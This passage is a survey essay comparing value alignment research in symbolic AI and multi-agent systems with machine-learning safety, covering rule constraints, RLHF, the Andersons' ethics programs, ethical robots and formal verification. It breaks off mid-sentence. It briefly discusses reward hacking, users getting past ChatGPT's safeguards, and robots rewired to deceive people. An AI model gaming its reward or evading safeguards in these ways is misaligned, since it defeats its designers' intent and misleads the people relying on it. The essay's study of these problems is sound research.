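# Value alignment in symbolic AI and multi-agent systems research, compared with machine-learning safety

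## Two research communities and the phrase they came to share

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave in line with human values. Two research communities have worked on it, largely separately. One grew out of symbolic AI and the study of multi-agent systems, and since the 1990s its members have tried to give machines explicit principles, norms and values to reason with. The other, machine-learning safety, studies systems trained on data and tries to keep them from pursuing unintended or harmful goals. Both now use the term "value alignment", or just "alignment", but often mean different things by it.

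### Written rules and trained behaviour

Symbolic AI represents knowledge in explicit statements and rules and draws conclusions from them by inference. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, give an example that shows what this looks like when the knowledge concerns harm. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent obliges by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Their remedy is a constraint that the user writes down in advance:

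dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

This constraint means that, whatever f is, the agent must never bring about a situation in which f is neither on tape nor still a file. Let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the agent's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every way θ of filling in the variables in C and for every step j, whenever $W_0 \models C\theta$ then $W_j \models C\theta$. (The symbol ⊨ means "makes true".) So the agent must not create new violations, but it need not repair those already there. Before adding an action to its plan, the planning program checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. Deleting paper.tex fails the check if the file is not on tape, and the program then has to archive it first or look for another way to free the space. Someone who dislikes what the agent did can read the list of constraints,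 see which one is missing and add it.

A system trained from data has no such list. Its behaviour comes from numerical parameters, billions of them in a large language model, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs score well. Nobody wrote rules for this behaviour, and it is often hard to say whether the system follows any. But trained systems can be used more broadly. Weld and Etzioni had to assume that an agent knows its starting situation completely and correctly, that its actions have perfectly predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. Trained systems handle ordinary language and photographs, where no one could supply such a description.

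Both communities use the word "agent". Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) adopt the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's account, in which an agent operates without direct human intervention, responds to its environment, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. A multi-agent system contains several such programs, often with different owners and goals. An electronic marketplace is a typical example. Its operator cannot retrain the traders' programs and usually cannot inspect them, but can announce that sellers must deliver within two days of payment, watch for breaches and fine offenders. Such a rule is a norm, which states what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden for agents in given circumstances. This helps explain why researchers who study such systems came to treat good behaviour as a matter of public rules more than of any one program's inner goals.

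### Rewards, and learning them from people

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts and receives a number set by the reward function. Training adjusts the agent to maximise the expected total, usually with later rewards discounted: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ is a little below 1. The designer states the goal only through the reward function, so whatever it leaves out counts for nothing. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," he wrote. When a system scores well on the stated objective in a way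 its designers did not want, the result is called specification gaming or reward hacking.

One response is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and estimates a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. Observations alone never determine the function, since one that gives zero reward for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The method therefore also needs assumptions about how people choose. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game for the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is, so the robot can do well only by learning it from the person.

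In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two answers from a language model and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher, typically by treating the probability that a person prefers A to B as $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$, where r is the score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. People's values enter the process through a large number of choices between answers, without anyone having to state them. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) describes modern language models as heavily reliant on the technique.

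### A chronology, 1960 to 2018

Machine-learning safety researchers most often trace their field's beginning to a warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. His evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was a draughts-playing program that revised the weights in its own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener worried more about the speed of machines than their cleverness. A factory programmed to maximise its output of bottles might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they need to be certain beforehand that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Vishwanath and Slavkovik take this as the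 introduction of AI alignment, decades before machine ethics. That gives AI alignment too much of the credit, because the warning covers any machine with a stated purpose and applies equally to the file-deleting agent of 1994 and a trained model.

On the symbolic side, logicians and computer scientists met in Amsterdam in December 1991 for DEON (1991), the first international workshop on deontic logic in computer science. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In a 1994 paper subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe. They considered giving the agent a utility function, a numerical ranking of states of the world, but decided against it because finding the best plan might force the agent to examine every plan, whereas a constraint only rules some out. They conceded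 that constraints can express less than utility functions. Machine-learning safety later grew up around systems that optimise a number, so the two lines of research in effect chose differently between the options Weld and Etzioni had compared.

Over the next decade, research on giving machines the ability to make ethical judgements or act on ethical principles came to be called machine ethics. J. Storrs Hall wrote an essay called *Ethics for Machines* (2000). In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics, which *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) described as an attempt by computer scientists and philosophers to clarify the nature of a "newly emerging field". The label was still unsettled when Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), which lists machine morality, artificial morality and computational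 ethics as alternatives. The field was not purely symbolic. The symposium contributions they mention include a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions as well as a way of mechanising deontic logic. Their motive was practical, and their examples were driverless trains, hospital robots and a credit-card computer that had blocked Allen's card. They dismissed the idea that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate people.

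Researchers studying norms began to organise in the same years. The first Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems took place in Hatfield, England, in April 2005, and its programme, listed in dblp's *NORMAS 2005*, includes a paper on self-regulation in open electronic marketplaces. The participants' definition requires that agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms" (quoted in Boella, Grossi and van der Torre 2008, *NMAS Tutorial EASSS08*), so disobedience was part of the subject from the start. A second workshop in 2007 produced a longer consensus definition, recorded in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, which adds mechanisms to create, modify and enforce norms and to detect their violation.

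The phrase "value alignment" came later, from the other community. According to a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in the November 2014 essay on myths and moonshine. Russell proposed that the whole field change its aim and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values", in the words of a piece for the online magazine Edge. Machines would learn these values through long conversation with people and by studying human literature and history. In slides headed "Value alignment", Russell named the obvious difficulties: people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and values differ across cultures. Russell added that even systems less intelligent than humans would need value alignment if they worked among people.

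Members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with superhuman AI, adopted the term immediately. Another LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, includes a MIRI insider's recollection that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly, and that MIRI preferred plain "alignment". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, adopted it in 2015. Paul Christiano, who then wrote the blog *AI Control*, used it in 2016 and later renamed the blog. These are participants' memories, but the dated titles support them. Without the word "value", an "aligned" system may simply be one that tries to do what its operator intends, with no theory of value behind it.

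In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the general worry into topics that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on: negative side effects, reward hacking, supervision of systems that are impractical to check at every step, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. One example of a negative side effect is a robot knocking over a vase because its reward function did not account for vases. Weld and Etzioni would have recognised the problem, but their agent would have needed a constraint about vases, whereas Amodei and colleagues wanted a learner that leaves things undisturbed without anyone having to list them.

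### Where each side publishes

The symbolic and multi-agent researchers publish mainly at specialist conferences. AAMAS covers autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, KR covers knowledge representation and reasoning, COMMA covers computational models of argument, and JURIX covers legal knowledge and information systems. DEON began as a workshop and is now a conference. dblp's *17th DEON 2025* lists the papers from the July 2025 meeting in Vienna. The first, by Benoît Alcaraz, Emery Neufeld and Amro Najjar, is about norm avoidance in reinforcement learning.

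Machine-learning safety research appears at the large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Much of it also appears without peer review, in reports that AI laboratories publish themselves and on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion that took its name in July 2018. Some work crosses between the two communities' venues. For example, Markus Peschl and colleagues presented a reward-learning method at AAMAS in 2022. But a researcher who follows only one community's venues will miss most of what the other writes.

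### What the shared phrase covers

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to find out what people mean by "value alignment". The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer-science papers in English up to November 2023. Their search terms included "value align", "human preference" and "value-based reasoning", a term from the symbolic side, and they ran an additional search for multi-agent work. The searches returned about 730 results. The team kept papers that tried to define value alignment, at least implicitly, and also discussed the difficulty of achieving it. They then checked bibliographies for more papers and ended with 172. One person labelled passages by topic and grouped the labels into themes, using the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers and the full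 text of 85.

They found that publication began in earnest around 2015 and has generally risen since. But Russell's phrase dates only from 2014, so a search for it will find few earlier papers. The machine ethics of 2005 and the norms research of the same period mostly used other words, so the curve reflects the spread of the phrase at least as much as the growth of work on the problem.

The definitions McKinlay and colleagues collected do not agree. Some authors, such as Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, treat value alignment as coordinating objective functions so that the machine's matches the person's. McKinlay and colleagues trace this usage to the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Others state a broad goal with little guidance on how to reach it. Marc Serramia and colleagues, who work on multi-agent systems, define the problem through preferences over norms, a definition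 McKinlay and colleagues found "far removed from the others in the literature". Several papers offer no definition. The papers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, although a preference between two options is much more specific than a value such as fairness.

These differences give researchers separate tasks, and success at one would not advance the other. Researchers who aim to match objective functions start with human behaviour or feedback and produce a trained agent. Those who use Serramia's definition start with a set of candidate norms and a ranking of values, and produce a set of rules for a whole society of agents.

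McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that expresses and implements abstract values in varied contexts, given the cognitive limits of both and conflicting ethical and political demands. This definition is broad enough to cover both communities' work, so it doesn't identify which problem a given paper has solved. Its useful part is the word "ongoing", because they argue that values and circumstances change, so a system that is aligned when deployed will not stay aligned without monitoring and correction.

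Their sample underrepresents machine-learning safety, because much of that field's work appears in places they didn't cover. Scopus omits most workshops and many computer-science conferences, and they left out writing on non-academic platforms, though they acknowledged that it would give insight into the thinking of those who align many modern systems. Even so, the field's concerns appear throughout the papers they collected. About a quarter of the papers in the first round of coding cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* argued that AI could escape human control, and far more of the work is about learning reward functions than about which values a machine should have.

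## Programs that learned ethical principles from expert judgements

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, trained programs on people's choices between two options, much as reward models learn from choices between two answers. But they wanted the programs to produce a principle that anyone could read and object to. Their programs MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth needed very few examples, but someone had to make many decisions before the learning could start.

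### Kinds of ethical machine

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which he later explained for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Philosophy Now, 2009). An ethical-impact agent's actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that encourages its owner to be on time, and the robot jockeys that replaced children in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine programmed to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do, as a chess program represents the board and computes a move. A full ethical agent, of which humans are so far the only example, can also justify its judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about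 something) and free will.

Most machine ethicists set out to build what Moor called explicit ethical agents. The Andersons did so because a machine with principles can cite them to explain its actions. Moor's classification doesn't measure how well a machine behaves, and a cash machine that dispenses the correct amount is safer than a program that reasons carefully from a bad principle. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), their survey of the field, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues criticize Moor for never defining a moral agent, which leaves it unclear whether an autopilot is an agent.

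Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, described three ways of building moral machines. In a top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory and program it in. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its standards through learning or simulated evolution. A hybrid approach combines the two. Allen and colleagues pointed out that the top-down approach is difficult because philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and because no machine could compute all the consequences of an action, which continue without limit. They also doubted that training machines would be more dependable than bringing up children, which does not reliably produce moral adults.

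The Andersons began with a top-down program, JEREMY, which they wrote with Chris Armen of Amherst College. It follows Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that the user estimates the pleasure for each person an action affects, on a scale from −2 to +2, and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. The arithmetic is easy, but most ethicists reject the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five.

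Anderson and colleagues turned to W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises, making amends and avoiding harm, but offered only intuition for settling conflicts between them. Anderson and colleagues objected that relying on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They proposed a hybrid design that would take the duties from philosophers and learn from agreed cases how to balance them.

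### MedEthEx: three duties, four cases

MedEthEx gives advice on a single kind of dilemma, in which a doctor has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses three duties, drawn from the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. It leaves out the fourth principle, justice.

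Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably cause severe harm that the doctor could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence scores rate the action's likely effect on the patient's quality of life in the same way. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the doctor believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision rests on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

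The team trained the program on four cases, using the judgements of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's ethicist as the correct answers. The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
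| A patient refuses a drug that would only ease symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy, convinced that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| A patient refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The first patient will probably die without the antibiotic, but his refusal counts as fully autonomous. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting his refusal gives (−4, −4, 3). The program takes this triple as a positive example, meaning that accepting is preferable to trying again. The triple with its signs reversed, (4, 4, −3), is a negative example.

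It then applies inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The search starts from the rule that every action is preferable to every other, which wrongly covers the negative examples too. The program raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the negative examples drop out. If that also excludes a positive example, it adds an alternative clause. Write n, b and a for the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. After four cases, the program had learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

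- a ≥ 3
- n ≥ −1, b ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
- n ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
- b ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

For the religious patient, accepting the refusal satisfies the first condition and trying again satisfies none. The conditions mean that a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit, and should otherwise accept it.

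The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because the harm can be none, some or severe, the benefit also has three levels, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not (3 × 3 × 2). The rule gave what the team considered the correct answer in the 14 cases not used in training. Twelve of those answers follow from the training cases by comparison. For example, if a doctor should respect an autonomous refusal when the patient will die, the doctor should also respect it when less is at stake. The program had to extrapolate only in the other two cases, where a refusal that is not fully autonomous risks harm but no loss of quality of life.

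Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules partly because simple weights can't express how the duties relate. Their training cases support this if each duty has a positive weight and the action with the higher weighted total is preferred. The religious patient's case then requires $3w_a > 4(w_n + w_b)$ and the cancer patient's case requires $w_n + w_b > w_a$, which cannot both be true. But this depends on the scale, and nothing in medical ethics requires accepting a fully autonomous refusal to score +2. If it scored +8 instead, weights of 2 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases.

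### What someone has to decide first

Because the rule is readable, we can see how much depends on whoever fills in the scores. Suppose a second doctor thinks that the religious patient is refusing the antibiotic under pressure from his family. His refusal is then less than fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 on autonomy. The difference in favour of trying again becomes (4, 4, −2), which satisfies the third condition, and this one-point change reverses MedEthEx's advice to trying again. The doctor must answer the hard question, whether the man's refusal is really his own, before the program can recommend anything.

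The team knew that users would need help with scoring, so their interface presents a series of questions, based on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma, and converts the answers into scores. This should make the scoring more uniform, but it leaves much of the judgement to the people who write the questions.

The choice of duties and actions matters just as much. Anderson and colleagues count lack of money as an outside constraint on autonomy, so if a patient turns down an important treatment because he cannot afford it, under the rule the doctor should try to change his mind. The patient needs help paying for the treatment, but the program includes neither that action nor a duty of justice that would favour it.

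EthEl used the same rule without asking a doctor to approve each decision. It reminded patients to take their medicine and decided when to report a refusal to an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and the number of hours before that harm occurred, and gave similar figures for the lost benefit. Over time, the scores for reminding rose and those for staying silent fell, until the rule selected a reminder. If the patient ignored reminders, the rule eventually selected notifying the overseer.

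The Andersons justified reusing the rule by arguing that the same three duties were involved and that notifying the overseer corresponded to trying again. The analogy is loose, because a doctor who tries again is still talking to the patient, whereas a notification bypasses the patient. The overseer's figures also describe the drug and not the patient's reasons for refusing it, which matter a great deal in the original rule. The Andersons later wrote in Scientific American about a robot that used an ethical principle to time medication reminders, and Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a simulated and a real elder-care robot.

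MedEthEx handled one dilemma. Seventeen years later, Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, presented what they called the first algorithm to advise on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions.

### GenEth and its examination by ethicists

MedEthEx came with a preset list of duties, whereas GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) builds its list in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, names the ethically relevant features, such as harm, and says which action is preferable. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. If two cases have identical feature scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a feature that separates them or use a finer scale. This may be the project's best idea, because it forces experts to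 identify the difference between the cases that they are reacting to.

In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. The ethicist supplied six cases and five features: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. In another the driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. GenEth learned a clause that separates these cases by ranking an action higher if it keeps better to the speed limit and isn't much worse at preventing harm.

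Other clauses have no such proviso. Under one, an action is preferable if it keeps the car better in its lane, and under another, an action is preferable if it better prevents harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, the car should take control under the lane clause but leave the driver alone under the harm clause, so each action is preferable to the other. GenEth guarantees consistency only for the cases it has been given. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases could not cover everything and expected more cases to refine the rule, but someone would have to think of a case like the swerving driver before a car encountered it.

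The evaluation of GenEth adapted an earlier proposal, the Moral Turing Test. As Allen and colleagues describe that test, a judge reads pairs of actions, one by a human and one by a machine, and the machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. Humans often behave badly, so resembling them may be too low a standard. Anderson and Anderson therefore compared GenEth's answers with those of ethicists.

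Five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched GenEth's, and in every dilemma a majority agreed with it. This support is weaker than it looks because about 60 per cent of the questions were cases from GenEth's own training, and one of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with every answer. The other four matched GenEth on 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent), with individual rates from 75 to 89 per cent. Because each dilemma offers two actions, choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time. Anderson and Anderson thought that rewording the questions to emphasise the relevant features would raise the score. It probably would, but it would also tell the ethicists which features the designers had in mind.

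The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson replied that autonomous systems are unlikely to work in such a sensitive area, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They expected more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. Tolmeijer and colleagues reject keeping machines out of disputed cases, because deciding not to act is also a moral decision. EthEl illustrates their point, since staying silent was one of its options.

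The method's main strength is that anyone can trace an action back to a judgement, by finding the clause that decided the action and then the case from which the program learned that clause. Anderson and Anderson contrasted this with support vector machines, a statistical method whose models they considered almost useless for explanation. Their method also works with a handful of examples, which helps when experts must agree on every one. A reward model takes the whole text of both answers as input, so nobody has to choose duties or assign scores, but nobody can check what it has learned clause by clause.

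### The case among other ethical machines

By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 49 machine ethics papers describing 48 machines. They searched eight databases, which returned about 700 results, and followed up related work. They included only papers that implemented a system or gave enough detail for someone to build it. Two philosophers and a computer scientist had difficulty identifying the ethical theory in each paper, and could not agree on four of them even after several rounds of discussion. The team also sent its classifications to 45 of the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes, mostly minor.

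*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a newer overview, mainly of single agents. It covers only a selection of works, and rules are their most common source of ethical guidance. The works include 20 that use rules, 14 that use datasets or examples, 8 that calculate consequences and 7 that draw on virtues, with some in more than one group. The rules range from Kant's categorical imperative to the British Highway Code. MedEthEx is listed as rule-based because of its biomedical duties, although it learned from examples how to balance them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such sorting is partly subjective.

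Relying on ethicists, as the Andersons did, has become less common than surveying the public. Among the works that Zhong and colleagues list as learning from data, 3 drew on experts and 9 on surveys of the general public. All 9 survey-based works were published in 2018 or later. Surveys supply far more examples than ethicists can, but they record what people happen to think, whereas the Andersons wanted judgements that would stand up to expert scrutiny.

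Inductive logic programming is one of six families of techniques in the overview, alongside other uses of logic, utility calculations, case-based reasoning, supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Researchers evaluate systems built with these techniques on how fast they compute, how well their choices meet an ethical standard and how closely they match people's actual judgements. Some run experiments, as the Andersons did with their five ethicists, and others use formal methods.

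## Robots whose choices were simulated or proved in advance

GenEth's rules were consistent only for the cases an ethicist had entered, and a working robot will soon encounter new ones. Other researchers, mostly roboticists and software verification specialists, tried to check every action before the robot took it. They wrote the ethical principles themselves and focused on whether the check was reliable.

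### A veto and a simulator

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an ethical governor for armed military robots. When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor checks the situation against two sets of logical constraints, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and one forbids attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if firing breaks no prohibition and some obligation requires it. The governor also looks for a weapon and firing position that keep the damage to bystanders in proportion to the target's military importance. Arkin assumed that the robot could tell combatants from civilians, which is a large part of the problem. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, call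 the governor the earliest practical proposal of its kind, but point out that Arkin did not test it on real robots.

Vetoing a robot's actions cannot make it help anyone. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that would put itself at risk to keep a person from harm. Its "consequence engine" simulates each action the robot might take and predicts what will happen to the robot and everyone nearby. In their example, a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine rates the danger of each outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall.

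| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to her. In this case, the robot turns right and may bump into her before she reaches the hole.

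The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for the human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The stand-in could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it swerved to avoid collisions, so the ethical robot could save it by getting in its way. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. A laptop ran the simulation and a camera system tracked the robots, so the experiment left out most of the difficulty of perceiving danger.

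With one stand-in, the robot succeeded in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs with two stand-ins in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. In 16 runs the robot saved one stand-in, in 3 it saved both, and in 14 it saved neither.

In those 14 runs, the robot had time to save one stand-in. But it would start towards one, detect the danger to the other almost immediately and turn round, until it was too late to save either. Winfield called this dithering. The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Even without ethicists' input, the robot could usually have saved one by picking a stand-in at random and sticking with it. A reader of the blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots do this.

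By 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including this work and GenEth, all of them limited laboratory trials. Critics objected that such machines were just "safety plus", with a wider range of safe behaviour but no ethics. The reply was that preventing a stranger's fall is a moral act because of the intention behind it, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. That standard would also make a handrail ethical, since its designers intend it to prevent falls. The article also quotes a philosopher's more modest defence, that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action.

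### Proving what a program will choose

A robot that passes 33 tests may still fail the next one. Model checking is meant to cover every case by using a program to explore all the paths a system can take and test a logical property on each. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used model checking on a program that makes ethical choices.

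The program, called Ethan, is a rational agent, meaning it has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the designers assume its ordinary operation is ethical because engineers have tested or verified it. In exceptional circumstances, a separate planner proposes new plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. Ethan then ranks the plans by the principles they break, using an order of seriousness the designers have fixed for that context. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is losing power and can come down on a busy road, on an empty greenhouse or in a closed military zone. If the policy ranks harm to people above damage to property, and damage to property above trespass, Ethan picks the military zone.

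The model checker runs the agent's own code, so nobody has to write a separate description of the program, which might be inaccurate. The team proved that Ethan only picks a plan that breaks a principle if all the other available plans are worse.

That guarantee covers only the program's choice, given the information it has. If the planner labels the military zone as empty when soldiers are training there, or never proposes a suitable field nearby, Ethan chooses badly even though the theorem still holds. Fisher made the same point in workshop slides, saying that verifying the agent shows "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", but not what the whole system does.

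Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to the consequence engine. They needed a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They also proved that if the robot believes a human is in danger and has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. They could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the second human. The first human never falls, but the second falls with a probability of about 72 per cent.

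On the grid the robot always saves someone, whereas in the laboratory it lost both stand-ins in 14 of 33 runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can reach any square in a single move. Such a robot can't lose time by changing direction, which was the physical robot's main fault, so no proof about the model could have revealed that fault.

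They also checked the engine without any surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a fall or a collision, for the human or the robot. That makes $16^4 = 65{,}536$ cases, and in all of them the following was true:

$$\Box\,(\mathrm{sel}(a_1) \wedge \mathrm{fall}(a_1) \rightarrow \mathrm{fall}(a_2) \wedge \mathrm{fall}(a_3) \wedge \mathrm{fall}(a_4))$$

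The box means "always". Whenever the engine selects action $a_1$ and predicts that a human will fall, it also predicts a fall for each of the other three actions. This result no longer depends on the grid, but the robot's protection of people is only as good as the simulator's predictions.

Some of the engine's limits come from the principles it can express. It always gives humans priority over robots, so a robot would let itself be destroyed rather than move slightly too close to someone. It rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. It also evaluates only one action ahead, so the robot may enter a situation in which every remaining option is bad.

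*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full verification of complete, complex systems as unrealistic, partly because of their size and because some components, such as those that learn, are not symbolic. Researchers have continued to work on narrower targets. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith on a drone in changing surroundings, and work by Priya and Rao on loan-prediction systems and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

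### One changed line

A proof that a robot follows its principles is only as good as the principles, and these are easy to replace. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had two 60-centimetre humanoid robots play a game with two buttons on the floor, one of which brings a reward and the other a penalty. The robot standing in for a human doesn't know which is which. Its assistant does, and can do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. For each of these five actions, the assistant predicts where both robots will end up. It gives each robot's final position a desirability that rises with distance from the wrong button, $q_h$ for the human stand-in and $q_e$ for itself. A single line of code then sets the overall value q of the action:

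- ethical: $q = q_h$
- competitive: $q = q_e$
- aggressive: $q = -q_h$

The ethical version waved its arms and pointed to the right button whenever the stand-in headed for the wrong one. With the second formula, the assistant went to the rewarded button itself, whatever the stand-in did. With the third, whenever the stand-in headed for the right button, the assistant pointed it to the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield show only a few runs of each version, but these are enough to demonstrate that the same predictions can serve all three purposes.

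Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. That is true of this design, in which one module predicts and another evaluates. But a sales robot or a game opponent also needs to predict what people will do, so giving up on ethical robots would not prevent people from getting the prediction module, which is the dangerous part. Verification gives some protection, because the proof will fail if someone alters the code, provided that an honest person still holds the specification and runs the check. However, a manufacturer who wants an aggressive robot can write an aggressive specification and prove that the robot meets it. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their rules with a secure server before running, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer, and called for legislation.

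### Guaranteed safe AI

In machine-learning safety, the case for proof grew out of dissatisfaction with testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and that users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Stuart Russell and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio are among the co-authors. They propose that an AI system should come with three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound that others can check. A typical guarantee has the form

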